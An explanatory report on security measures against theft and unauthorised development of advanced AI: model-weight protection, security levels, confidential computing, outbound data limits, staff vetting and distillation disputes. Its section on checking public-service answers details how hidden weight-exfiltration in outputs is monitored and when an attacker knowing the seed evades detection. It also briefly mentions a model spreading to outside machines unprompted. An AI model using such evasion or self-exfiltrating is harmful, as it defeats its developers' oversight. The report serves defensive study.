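# Security measures against the unauthorised development of advanced AI: what they are, how well they work and which to fund first

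## What unauthorised development means and how it could happen

Unauthorised development of AI means building, copying or modifying an advanced AI system without the permission of whoever is entitled to give it. Examples include a hacker copying a company's model, an engineer taking training methods to a competitor, and a government training a powerful system in a hidden data centre after promising other governments that it would not. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then write prose and software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many ways to prevent unauthorised development, including locked-down servers, export rules for chips, and treaties. The proposals differ enormously in cost, and some would be useless against some of the people they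 are meant to stop.

### Who gives permission

Today the authoriser is usually the company that made the model, which decides who may use it, on what terms, and whether anyone outside the company may have a copy. Governments can also bar certain buyers from certain chips, and some legislators want them to be able to halt domestic projects. In July 2026, US House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

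An agreement between states could also determine which AI development is authorised. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. If states signed it, training runs that are now routine for American companies could become unauthorised.

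In a dispute from the summer of 2026, the authorisers overlapped. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and accessed similar machines in Thailand. Anthropic could permit or refuse training on Fable's outputs, and the US government could permit or refuse access to the chips. The accusation does not concern the permission of the Chinese government, which has rejected similar charges before. American companies also disagree about how serious the offence is. According to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China's AI surge amid 'distillation' accusations*,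 Anthropic's head of public policy calls such copying "IP theft and industrial espionage", whereas Microsoft, Meta and others want a legal and commercial framework to deal with it, even where the copying is illegal.

Someone with a valid password can still act without authorisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts employees as acting without authorisation when they pass a secret to someone who is not entitled to see it, even if they are entitled to see it themselves.

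### Weights, compute and ideas

A developer starts with an architecture, the structure of the model before it has learned anything. Training then runs data through that structure and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model or change it. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips.

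Training an advanced AI model is very expensive, but running a trained one is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Prices and models have changed since then, but a gap of this kind explains why a thief would rather steal the weights than repeat the training.

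The other thing worth taking is knowledge of the techniques and designs that make AI systems better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Some concern training itself, some improve a model after its main training, and some make a finished model run faster or answer better. Through such insights, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so the same chips could do what had taken roughly three times as many a year earlier.

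Model weights are far larger than insights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and one terabyte could hold over 300 million pages of plain text at about three kilobytes a page. A defender has some hope of noticing when that much data leaves a building. An insight may fit on a single page. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some insights are much larger, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

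### Six routes

Stealing the weights is the shortest route, because the thief gets a finished model. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: compute to run the model, and its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The theft doesn't teach the thief how to build the next model, so it loses value as better models appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Models have leaked, however.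 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral.

Someone who obtains research knowledge instead gains the ability to build models but has none to run at first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before its publication could have used it to improve every model it trained from then on. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers, and an actor without those can do little with the method except sell it. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. An employee could take secrets about training methods in the same way.

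Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require a break-in, because the copier can query the original through its public service. An April 2026 memo from Kratsios described foreign actors working through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the resulting models match the originals at a fraction of the cost, though only on select benchmarks. The copier never receives the original weights and still needs its own model and the chips to train it. It is also unclear how much distillation contributes to a strong model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, but Hamit notes that some experts doubt Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two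 launched so close together.

Another actor may lack only hardware, and may buy restricted chips through intermediaries or rent them in a country where they are legal. Chips may be all that an experienced AI company needs, but a small violent group would not have the staff or methods to train anything dangerous, however many chips it had.

Training in secret with one's own resources involves no theft, and a company's security team would never see it. It is unauthorised only where a government or an agreement has forbidden it. No outsider can withdraw the resulting system, but the actor can use only the resources it can make or quietly accumulate, and it is most likely to run short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked remarks reported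 by Transformer. A covert project would face a similar shortage and would also have to hide any chips it obtained.

The last route is to modify an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The developer has already agreed to the copying, but the later modification may be unauthorised if a licence, a law or an agreement forbids it. The modifier gets much of what a weight thief gets, without paying for it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that open release limits anyone's capacity to monitor use and misuse. Safeguards meant to survive modification remain at an early stage, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). However, open models are on average less capable than closed ones, and the largest tend to need commercial data centres to run, whose operators the authorities can contact.

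One of these routes can lead to another. If the allegations against Moonshot are right, it combined distillation with restricted chips, then planned to release Kimi K3's full weights, which would let anyone modify the model.

### What people fear

The scenario that needs the fewest steps is a violent group using a powerful model that has no safeguards. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short description of the problem for people who might work on it, describes such a group using the model to create a biological weapon. The group would not have to train a model, but it would need stolen or open weights, enough compute to run them, and people who could do the laboratory work that the model described. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that methods for improving a model after training are cheap, so a small team on its own might improve a public model.

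A rival state could do more with a stolen model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do the critical parts of that research, each advance could speed up the next and a lead of weeks or months might become permanent, though she says nobody knows how long the decisive period would be. If the acceleration is weak, the thief gains a good model and some time, but if it is strong, the thief might build a superintelligence without adequate safety measures and lose control of it. *Securing AI from exfiltration* also describes a state that uses a stolen model for surveillance, military power and economic control, making a totalitarian government very hard to remove.

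A covert project run without safety work could end in the same loss of control, even if nothing was stolen. Its leaders could not invite outside testers or publish warnings without revealing the project, and they would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push known developers towards caution. Some researchers also fear that a model could end up on machines outside its developer's control without anyone having decided to copy it there.

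Leaks vary in how dangerous they are. A technique that improves medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the spread of general improvements does society net harm.

### Attacker classes and security levels

Most people in the field rate defences against theft on a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and matches each to a security level, SL1 to SL5.

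| | Attacker class (OC) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
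| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and OC5 covers the few operations they care about most. RAND says that a system at SL4 "likely" stops its attackers, but that one at SL5 can only plausibly be claimed to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for data centres, keeps that caution. A developer may also be at two levels at once, for example SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights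 are the likelier target.

The scale measures only resistance to theft. A data centre in California that fully met SL5 would not stop a government from training its own model or a company from renting chips in Thailand.

People who accept all of this still disagree about where effort should go. Some would protect model weights first, because they are the finished product and are stored in few places. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to make the highest level of protection available. Others would concentrate on research knowledge, staff access and model outputs, since a stolen idea can be used to improve one model after another. A third group would control chips and rented computing power, which all six routes eventually require. A fourth, including Scher and colleagues, thinks that only agreements or threats between states can stop a covert project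 that company security would not affect. Still others think that trying to restrict who has advanced AI will fail or cost too much, and would rather spend the money preparing for a world in which many actors have it.

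## First view: protect the model weights

The case for protecting model weights first is that they are valuable and, because the files are so large, hard to steal unnoticed. A thief who has a copy avoids the cost of training and, as RAND pointed out in 2024, the work of assembling the training methods and the data (rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes for GPT-4).

The other parts of an AI system are harder to protect. Developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often get similar data without stealing it. Many engineers and researchers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can memorise it. By contrast, hardly anyone needs to read the weights, although programs use them constantly. A researcher studying how a model answers a thousand questions, for example, can work from the answers without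 access to the weights file.

In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call weights "uniquely defensible assets" because of their size. A developer that cares more about its ideas would still have to protect its weights, since someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them. The researchers therefore treat weight security as the foundation for any protection of ideas.

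Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but this is much less reassuring if the stolen model can do AI research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own research and earns more by using its best models internally than by offering them to customers.

These reports agree, but the same people wrote several of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had different authors. Sella Nevo worked on RAND's 2024 report and on its later study of algorithmic insights, and Asher Brass-Gershovich led that study and co-wrote the IAPS report.

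### From 38 attack vectors to 262 controls

Most later work on weight security builds on RAND's 2024 report. The report lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get at the weights) in nine categories, and recommends 167 security measures across the five security levels. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It kept an attack vector on the list if it found evidence that someone had used the vector in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

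The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND rounded and averaged their answers, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The result is a careful summary of professional opinion. Nobody has measured how often real attackers get past each level, and probably nobody could, because so few state operations become public.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, gives security teams the extra detail they need to build or audit a system at SL3, the level that should stop organised criminals and insiders. Its 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. They are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RAND designed them to be introduced in stages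 and estimates that this would take a company six to 12 months, though one that already follows the NIST catalogue would presumably start well ahead.

For the highest level, SL5, Thiergart and colleagues have written version 0.1 of a standard, dated March 2026 and released in May. Its 43 controls, in ten of NIST's families, cover only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, custom chip features and staff programmes. They add to existing government rules for highly sensitive systems, so a company that adopted the standard would have at least as much to do as under the 262. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its page on the project, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path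 SL5 will probably come too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The most basic defence is to keep fewer copies of the model weights and let fewer people access them. If a company keeps a model on forty machines, an attacker needs to break into only one. The first two measures in a RAND table of controls for model weights are to encrypt them and to restrict access by role and privilege, so that people can open only what their jobs require.

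Most staff need only an interface that returns a model's answers and has no command for copying the weights. RAND's 2024 report recommends such interfaces from SL3 upwards. Some work needs direct access to the weights, including further training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers do. Thiergart and colleagues would allow this work only through programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed beforehand. They would ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights, which would inconvenience researchers who are used to running code, checking the result and adjusting it.

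One trusted employee could still copy the weights, perhaps because a foreign intelligence service has blackmailed them. Two-person approval guards against this by blocking sensitive commands until a second authorised person agrees. Cryptography can enforce the rule by splitting a key between the two people so that neither part decrypts anything alone. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two to be a weight custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They apply a similar rule to rooms, where two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules don't help if both people are working for the thief. NIST suggests rotating the duty, which makes it harder for a pair to collude.

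### Isolated networks and one-way links

Thiergart and colleagues describe an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working.

Inside this network are smaller ones called weight enclaves, which hold the most powerful models and the machines that need direct access to them. An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Everything else is kept outside where possible, including research experiments that AI models write and run themselves, because humans may not have fully reviewed that code. An attacker who breaks into the wider network would still have to break into an enclave to reach the weights.

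An enclave has to receive prompts and send out answers. A one-way link, or data diode, can let prompts in without opening a way out. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so a hacked computer cannot make it carry data backwards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes such links in a design for data centres that run finished models. But the answers still need an outgoing link, and even a one-way link could carry stolen weights out with them.

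### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, software with full privileges, or an attacker who has taken over the server, can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret during the calculation by using hardware that protects its memory from the rest of the machine.

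In the design Thiergart and colleagues want, protection begins when an AI chip starts up. The chip checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature, and rejects anything else. It records what it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that the surrounding server cannot read. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks this signed record, called the attestation, and releases the weights only if the record comes from a genuine chip running approved firmware. The chip then cuts off the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does its calculations. It encrypts any data it will return before restoring the server's access. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the traffic between them needs encryption too.

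Chips on the market do only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. An attacker who defeats the processor may therefore defeat the AI chip's protection too. Chip makers also don't promise to resist physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer worried about other customers, but SL5 has to account for a state that gets an agent into the building.

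Even if every chip enforced its rules perfectly, an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because it shows only that a chip is running approved code. Thiergart and colleagues know of two promising defences. In a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks that operations come in an approved order. A developer could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks anything, alone or in combination. This second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's own software more complicated. Neither approach is certain to work for everything a developer does with a model.

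IAPS also lists side channels as a gap. Chips give off electromagnetic signals and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware probably has poor defences against this. Outside researchers can't easily check, because the manufacturers keep their designs private.

A company can't fix most of these problems after buying the chips, because engineers have to design the security features into the silicon before manufacture. A buyer who wants them in 2028 has to ask years earlier. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all the areas of AI security they considered.

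### Buildings, tampering and the secure weight module

Someone with physical access to a machine can try attacks that no network defence will detect. Thiergart and colleagues model their defence on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevents anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. Guards must respond within five minutes to an alarm in any area where sensitive material is out in the open.

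The building also has to keep signals in. For racks that process the most sensitive models, the draft calls for 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. It leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels and who should certify the building. The current version assigns certification to the company's own security chief, but leaves open how much that is worth compared with a government inspection.

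Hardware can arrive compromised. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation, and Thiergart and colleagues worry about someone altering a chip in the factory, because a backdoor in the chip could bypass every other protection. They want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Sampling might catch a design fault but could easily miss a few altered chips in a large shipment, so they also call for physical inspection of critical hardware. Once installed, a chip should detect attempts to open or probe it, and it may respond by erasing its data.

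A secure weight module would take these ideas further. Gekker and colleagues describe it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware for protecting weights from theft or misuse, and their experts ranked it eighth in importance. The closest familiar device is the hardware security module, which banks use to store cryptographic keys. It uses a key to sign or decrypt data on request, but has no command for releasing the key. A weight module would presumably work the same way, taking in prompts and returning answers without releasing the weights.

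Such a module is hard to scale up to a leading model. A bank's key takes up a few dozen bytes and a small processor can use it, but a leading model needs terabytes of fast memory and many powerful chips that run hot and break down. Either all of that hardware has to fit inside the tamper-resistant shell, or the weights have to leave the shell in encrypted form. Gekker and colleagues list the module as something for engineers to design and build, so it can't be relied on yet.

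### Limiting how much data can leave

All the defences so far try to keep an attacker away from the weights. An outbound limit assumes that the attacker has already reached them and restricts how fast they can leave. The time needed to remove a model is its size divided by the permitted rate:

time = size ÷ rate

If outgoing data were limited to 4 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 250 days to remove a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model, even using the whole allowance. A thief who could first compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would need about 62 days. This compression makes the file four times smaller but usually lowers the model's quality.

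| Outbound data per day | Time to remove 1 TB | Time if the file is four times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 20 GB | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 4 GB | 250 days | 62.5 days |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 250 days |

A defender should plan around the right-hand column, because a thief may accept a lower-quality copy of the model. The limit also has to apply to all copies combined. If four enclaves hold the same model and each may send out 4 gigabytes a day, an attacker inside all four can take a quarter from each and finish in 62 days without compressing anything. Keeping fewer copies therefore makes the outbound limit more effective.

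Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls all the software and nobody has noticed. Most security depends on either keeping attackers out or spotting them. This method is attractive because it still gives the defender months of protection when both have failed. Those months are most useful if somebody spends them looking for the intruder, or if the model will be out of date by the time they end. The draft doesn't fix a number, because the right limit depends on the model's size and how long its owner needs to keep it secret.

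A strict limit on outgoing data also restricts legitimate use. Four gigabytes a day is about 370 kilobits a second, slower than an early home broadband line. At roughly four bytes to a token, that allows a billion tokens of text a day, which might be plenty for a company's own researchers. But a public service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would have to turn away more than 99 per cent of its traffic. The limit therefore suits a model used mostly inside the company, which is the kind the SL5 draft is meant for. Even for such a model, the draft suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or sending only a summary of many results. If legitimate outputs ever approach the size of the model itself, the method stops working, and the draft acknowledges that a developer would then need other controls.

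### Checking the answers of a public service

A company that sells access to its model has to send large amounts of text to customers. An attacker who controls one of the company's servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, because a language model chooses each token partly at random. Several tokens would often be acceptable, and the attacker can encode data in the choice between them.

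*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check answers despite this randomness. The server calculates all its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. In the proposed design, a gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records, works out which tokens the model should have produced, and flags answers that differ. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the checking server can process the finished text in one pass, whereas the original server had to produce it token by token.

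Honest servers don't match perfectly, however. Chips round off their calculations, and the order in which they add numbers can vary with how busy they are. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments this could happen at about 2 per cent of positions. The checker has to accept such tokens, and an attacker can hide information among them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculated the most information any attacker could send using only tokens the checker would accept.

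They tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could send out to under 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which slows theft at least 200-fold. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the time to steal a 1-terabyte model rises from about one day to more than 200. This delay is close to what the 4-gigabyte limit achieves, and the service can keep all its customers. These figures assume the worst case, and a real attacker would probably be slower.

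The false alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1 in 100 in their abstract but as 1 in 10,000 in the body of the paper. Both rates are per token, and a batch of 250 answers might contain 70,000 tokens, so even at the lower rate an honest server would set off about seven false alarms per batch.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran into this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* when they tested the earlier method with the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token the method classes as dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left the choice of rule to users. With the simplest rule, the method raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of the honest batches and missed every batch from one type of attacker.

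Their own monitor checks whole answers and accumulates evidence. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches, and in particular how often these occur where the tokens were not close to tied, since rounding rarely explains those. The score starts at 1. Roughly speaking, answers with more of these mismatches than expected multiply it upwards, clean answers lower it, and the alarm goes off at 200. If the honest traffic used for calibration resembles the later traffic, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long it runs.

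When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers and with no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can choose to hide the message only where rounding errors are common, and results against that attacker varied by model. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers are noisier.

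That undetected leak would come to a little under 1 gigabyte a day for a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, assuming four bytes to a token and an attacker who controls all of the traffic. A 1-terabyte model would take nearly three years to steal this way, or about nine months if the thief first shrank it to a quarter of its size. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers, and would let someone open an encrypted copy of the weights that they had already obtained by another route. Under the SL5 draft, such keys stay in a part of the chip that the server can't read, which would stop them leaking this way if the chip's protection holds.

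The models tested in both papers were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither paper includes a test against a skilled team trying to defeat a live service. Rinberg and colleagues also have to assume that the attacker has not reached the checking server or the logs, can't predict which answers will be checked, and has no other way to get data out of the building. They present the method as one layer among several. If the rest of the building is secured, it could give a public service much of the protection that a strict limit on outbound data gives an internal one.

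### Running a model and training one

Most of these defences work best on a machine that does one job and never changes. Running a finished model, known as inference, comes close to that. The machine loads the weights once, then receives prompts and sends back answers, which are tiny compared with the model.

RAND's design for a secure inference data centre, published in August 2026, takes advantage of this. It divides the facility into strictly separated parts, joins them with one-way links and gives each component only the features it needs. RAND would use formal methods for the most important components. These are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. They take a lot of work and apply to one exact version of a system, so they suit small components that stay the same for years. RAND intends the facility to meet SL5 and says it could be built now with proven technology.

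That sounds much more optimistic than the SL5 draft, which depends on chips that don't exist yet. This is partly because RAND's design gives up a great deal of flexibility. Its data centre has limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that the facility is feasible still rests on engineering judgement.

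Training can't run under the same restrictions. Researchers change the code all the time, and every change would invalidate a proof or require a new approval. New data keeps arriving, and some of it may contain material planted to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area for screening, but they admit that the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker.

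Training across several sites raises a further problem, because each site works out how the weights should change and the sites must combine their results before they can continue. In the simplest arrangement, each update contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Sending a single 1-terabyte update through a limit of 4 gigabytes a day would take 250 days, and a training run needs a very large number of updates. A limit high enough for the updates would also let the weights through, because both are the same kind of data and about the same size. Inference doesn't have this problem because it sends out a few kilobytes of text, which is easy to distinguish from a terabyte of weights.

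Thiergart and colleagues therefore confine each weight enclave to one site and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one exchange of drives a day, but they accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. A company could avoid the problem by putting all its training chips in one place, if it could find enough electricity there. Otherwise, it might run its finished models at a highly secure site after training them somewhere the weights were much easier to steal.

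## Second view: protect research knowledge, staff access and model outputs

A rival that can't steal a company's model weights might hire one of the company's engineers, or buy subscriptions to the model and record its answers. Neither would give the rival an exact copy of the model. But people who hold the second view expect companies to spend heavily on guarding the weights while much of what makes them valuable reaches rivals through staff and customers.

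Recording answers is cheap. If a service charged ten times the running cost that RAND cited in 2024, ten billion tokens of answers would cost less than $500,000, which is under a twentieth of the budget RAND's scale allows for a standard state operation. The answers would take up about 40 gigabytes, and a public service can't block them with a strict limit on outgoing data. Checking whether the model wrote the answers doesn't help either, because the recorded answers are genuine. Anyone copying a model this way still needs chips and staff.

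### What research knowledge is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the early case for guarding ideas in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the laboratories were already discovering the methods they would need to build AI as capable as people, so a spy who stole those methods could do more damage than one who stole a model that would soon be out of date. He thought American companies' secrets could easily come to be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. Yet he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that the companies hardly checked employees' backgrounds or separated projects.

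His lower figure is plausible. Better methods have historically halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would cut it to an eighth, and almost two and a half years would make up for the 12.5-fold chip shortage that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng described.

A thief would gain less than this in practice, because researchers have published many of the methods behind the historical trend, a competent rival makes its own discoveries, and some methods may help only on larger clusters than the rival has. Still, stolen methods are especially useful to a developer that is short of chips, and American export rules are meant to leave Chinese companies short of them.

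Aschenbrenner argued that ideas don't always leak and are worth protecting, since quantitative trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal one in an hour's conversation. Secrecy is easier for trading firms than for AI companies, though, because they never had a tradition of publishing their best work and don't sell the public a product that demonstrates it.

### Controlling what staff can see

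The first measure is to give staff access only to what they need for their work. An engineer who repairs the system that prepares training data can open that system's code, but can't read the results of experiments on the model's architecture. Separating projects takes this further by giving each group its own code, documents, chat channels and perhaps rooms. A spy recruited in one group then learns one part of the method, and only a few senior people know how all the parts fit together.

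Access logs record who opened or copied each document, so security staff can ask why someone is reading files unrelated to their job. Logs work better for documents than for ideas, because they can't record what an engineer remembers.

Even large thefts of documents can go unnoticed for a long time. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took the 500 documents Thiergart mentioned, began uploading Google's confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, according to the US Justice Department's indictment. Google noticed the uploads only in December 2023. By then he had started an AI company in China, and a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.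 The verdict may deter other engineers, but it came more than three and a half years after the first upload and can't undo what anyone learned from the files.

Background checks are meant to stop such a person from getting access. A company can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and criminal record, but it can't search a government's intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend that companies and governments work together on vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI. The existing US security clearance is a poor fit because it normally requires American citizenship, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The companies would have to either keep those researchers away from the most sensitive work or persuade the government to create another kind of check.

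Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that states and competitors may put pressure on staff after they join. A check at hiring can't detect this, so vetting has to continue throughout employment, with attention to sudden debts, threats to relatives abroad and other changes that might make someone easier to coerce.

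When an employee leaves, the company can cut off their accounts the same day, take back their devices and review what they downloaded in their last months, but it can do little about what they know. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer isn't allowed to take a secret training recipe to the new job but can use general skill and experience, and the two are hard to separate.

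Companies have started to hire people who know how spies work. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures suggest that the companies take espionage more seriously than they did when Aschenbrenner wrote, although hiring experienced people doesn't show how many spies they catch.

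### What separation costs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had the same problem. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, won an exception for a regular meeting where scientists could discuss the whole project, because he thought this would help them solve problems faster. They worked fast, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

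AI researchers would lose something similar. A team that can't see other teams' failed experiments may repeat them, and each failure can use up expensive computing time. A problem in the training data may show up only months later, as odd model behaviour noticed by a group that isn't allowed to look at the data. Separation probably does the least harm where the work already divides neatly, for example between chip design and training methods, and the most where people are still working out what to try. A company could keep exploratory research fairly open within a small vetted group and restrict a method more tightly once it has proved valuable.

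Separation also makes it harder for staff to raise concerns. Someone who sees only one part of a project may not realise that it's dangerous, and someone who does may fear that the team watching for spies will treat a complaint as a leak. Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two. He says that he warned the board about weak security and that the company later dismissed him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denies that his warnings led to his dismissal.

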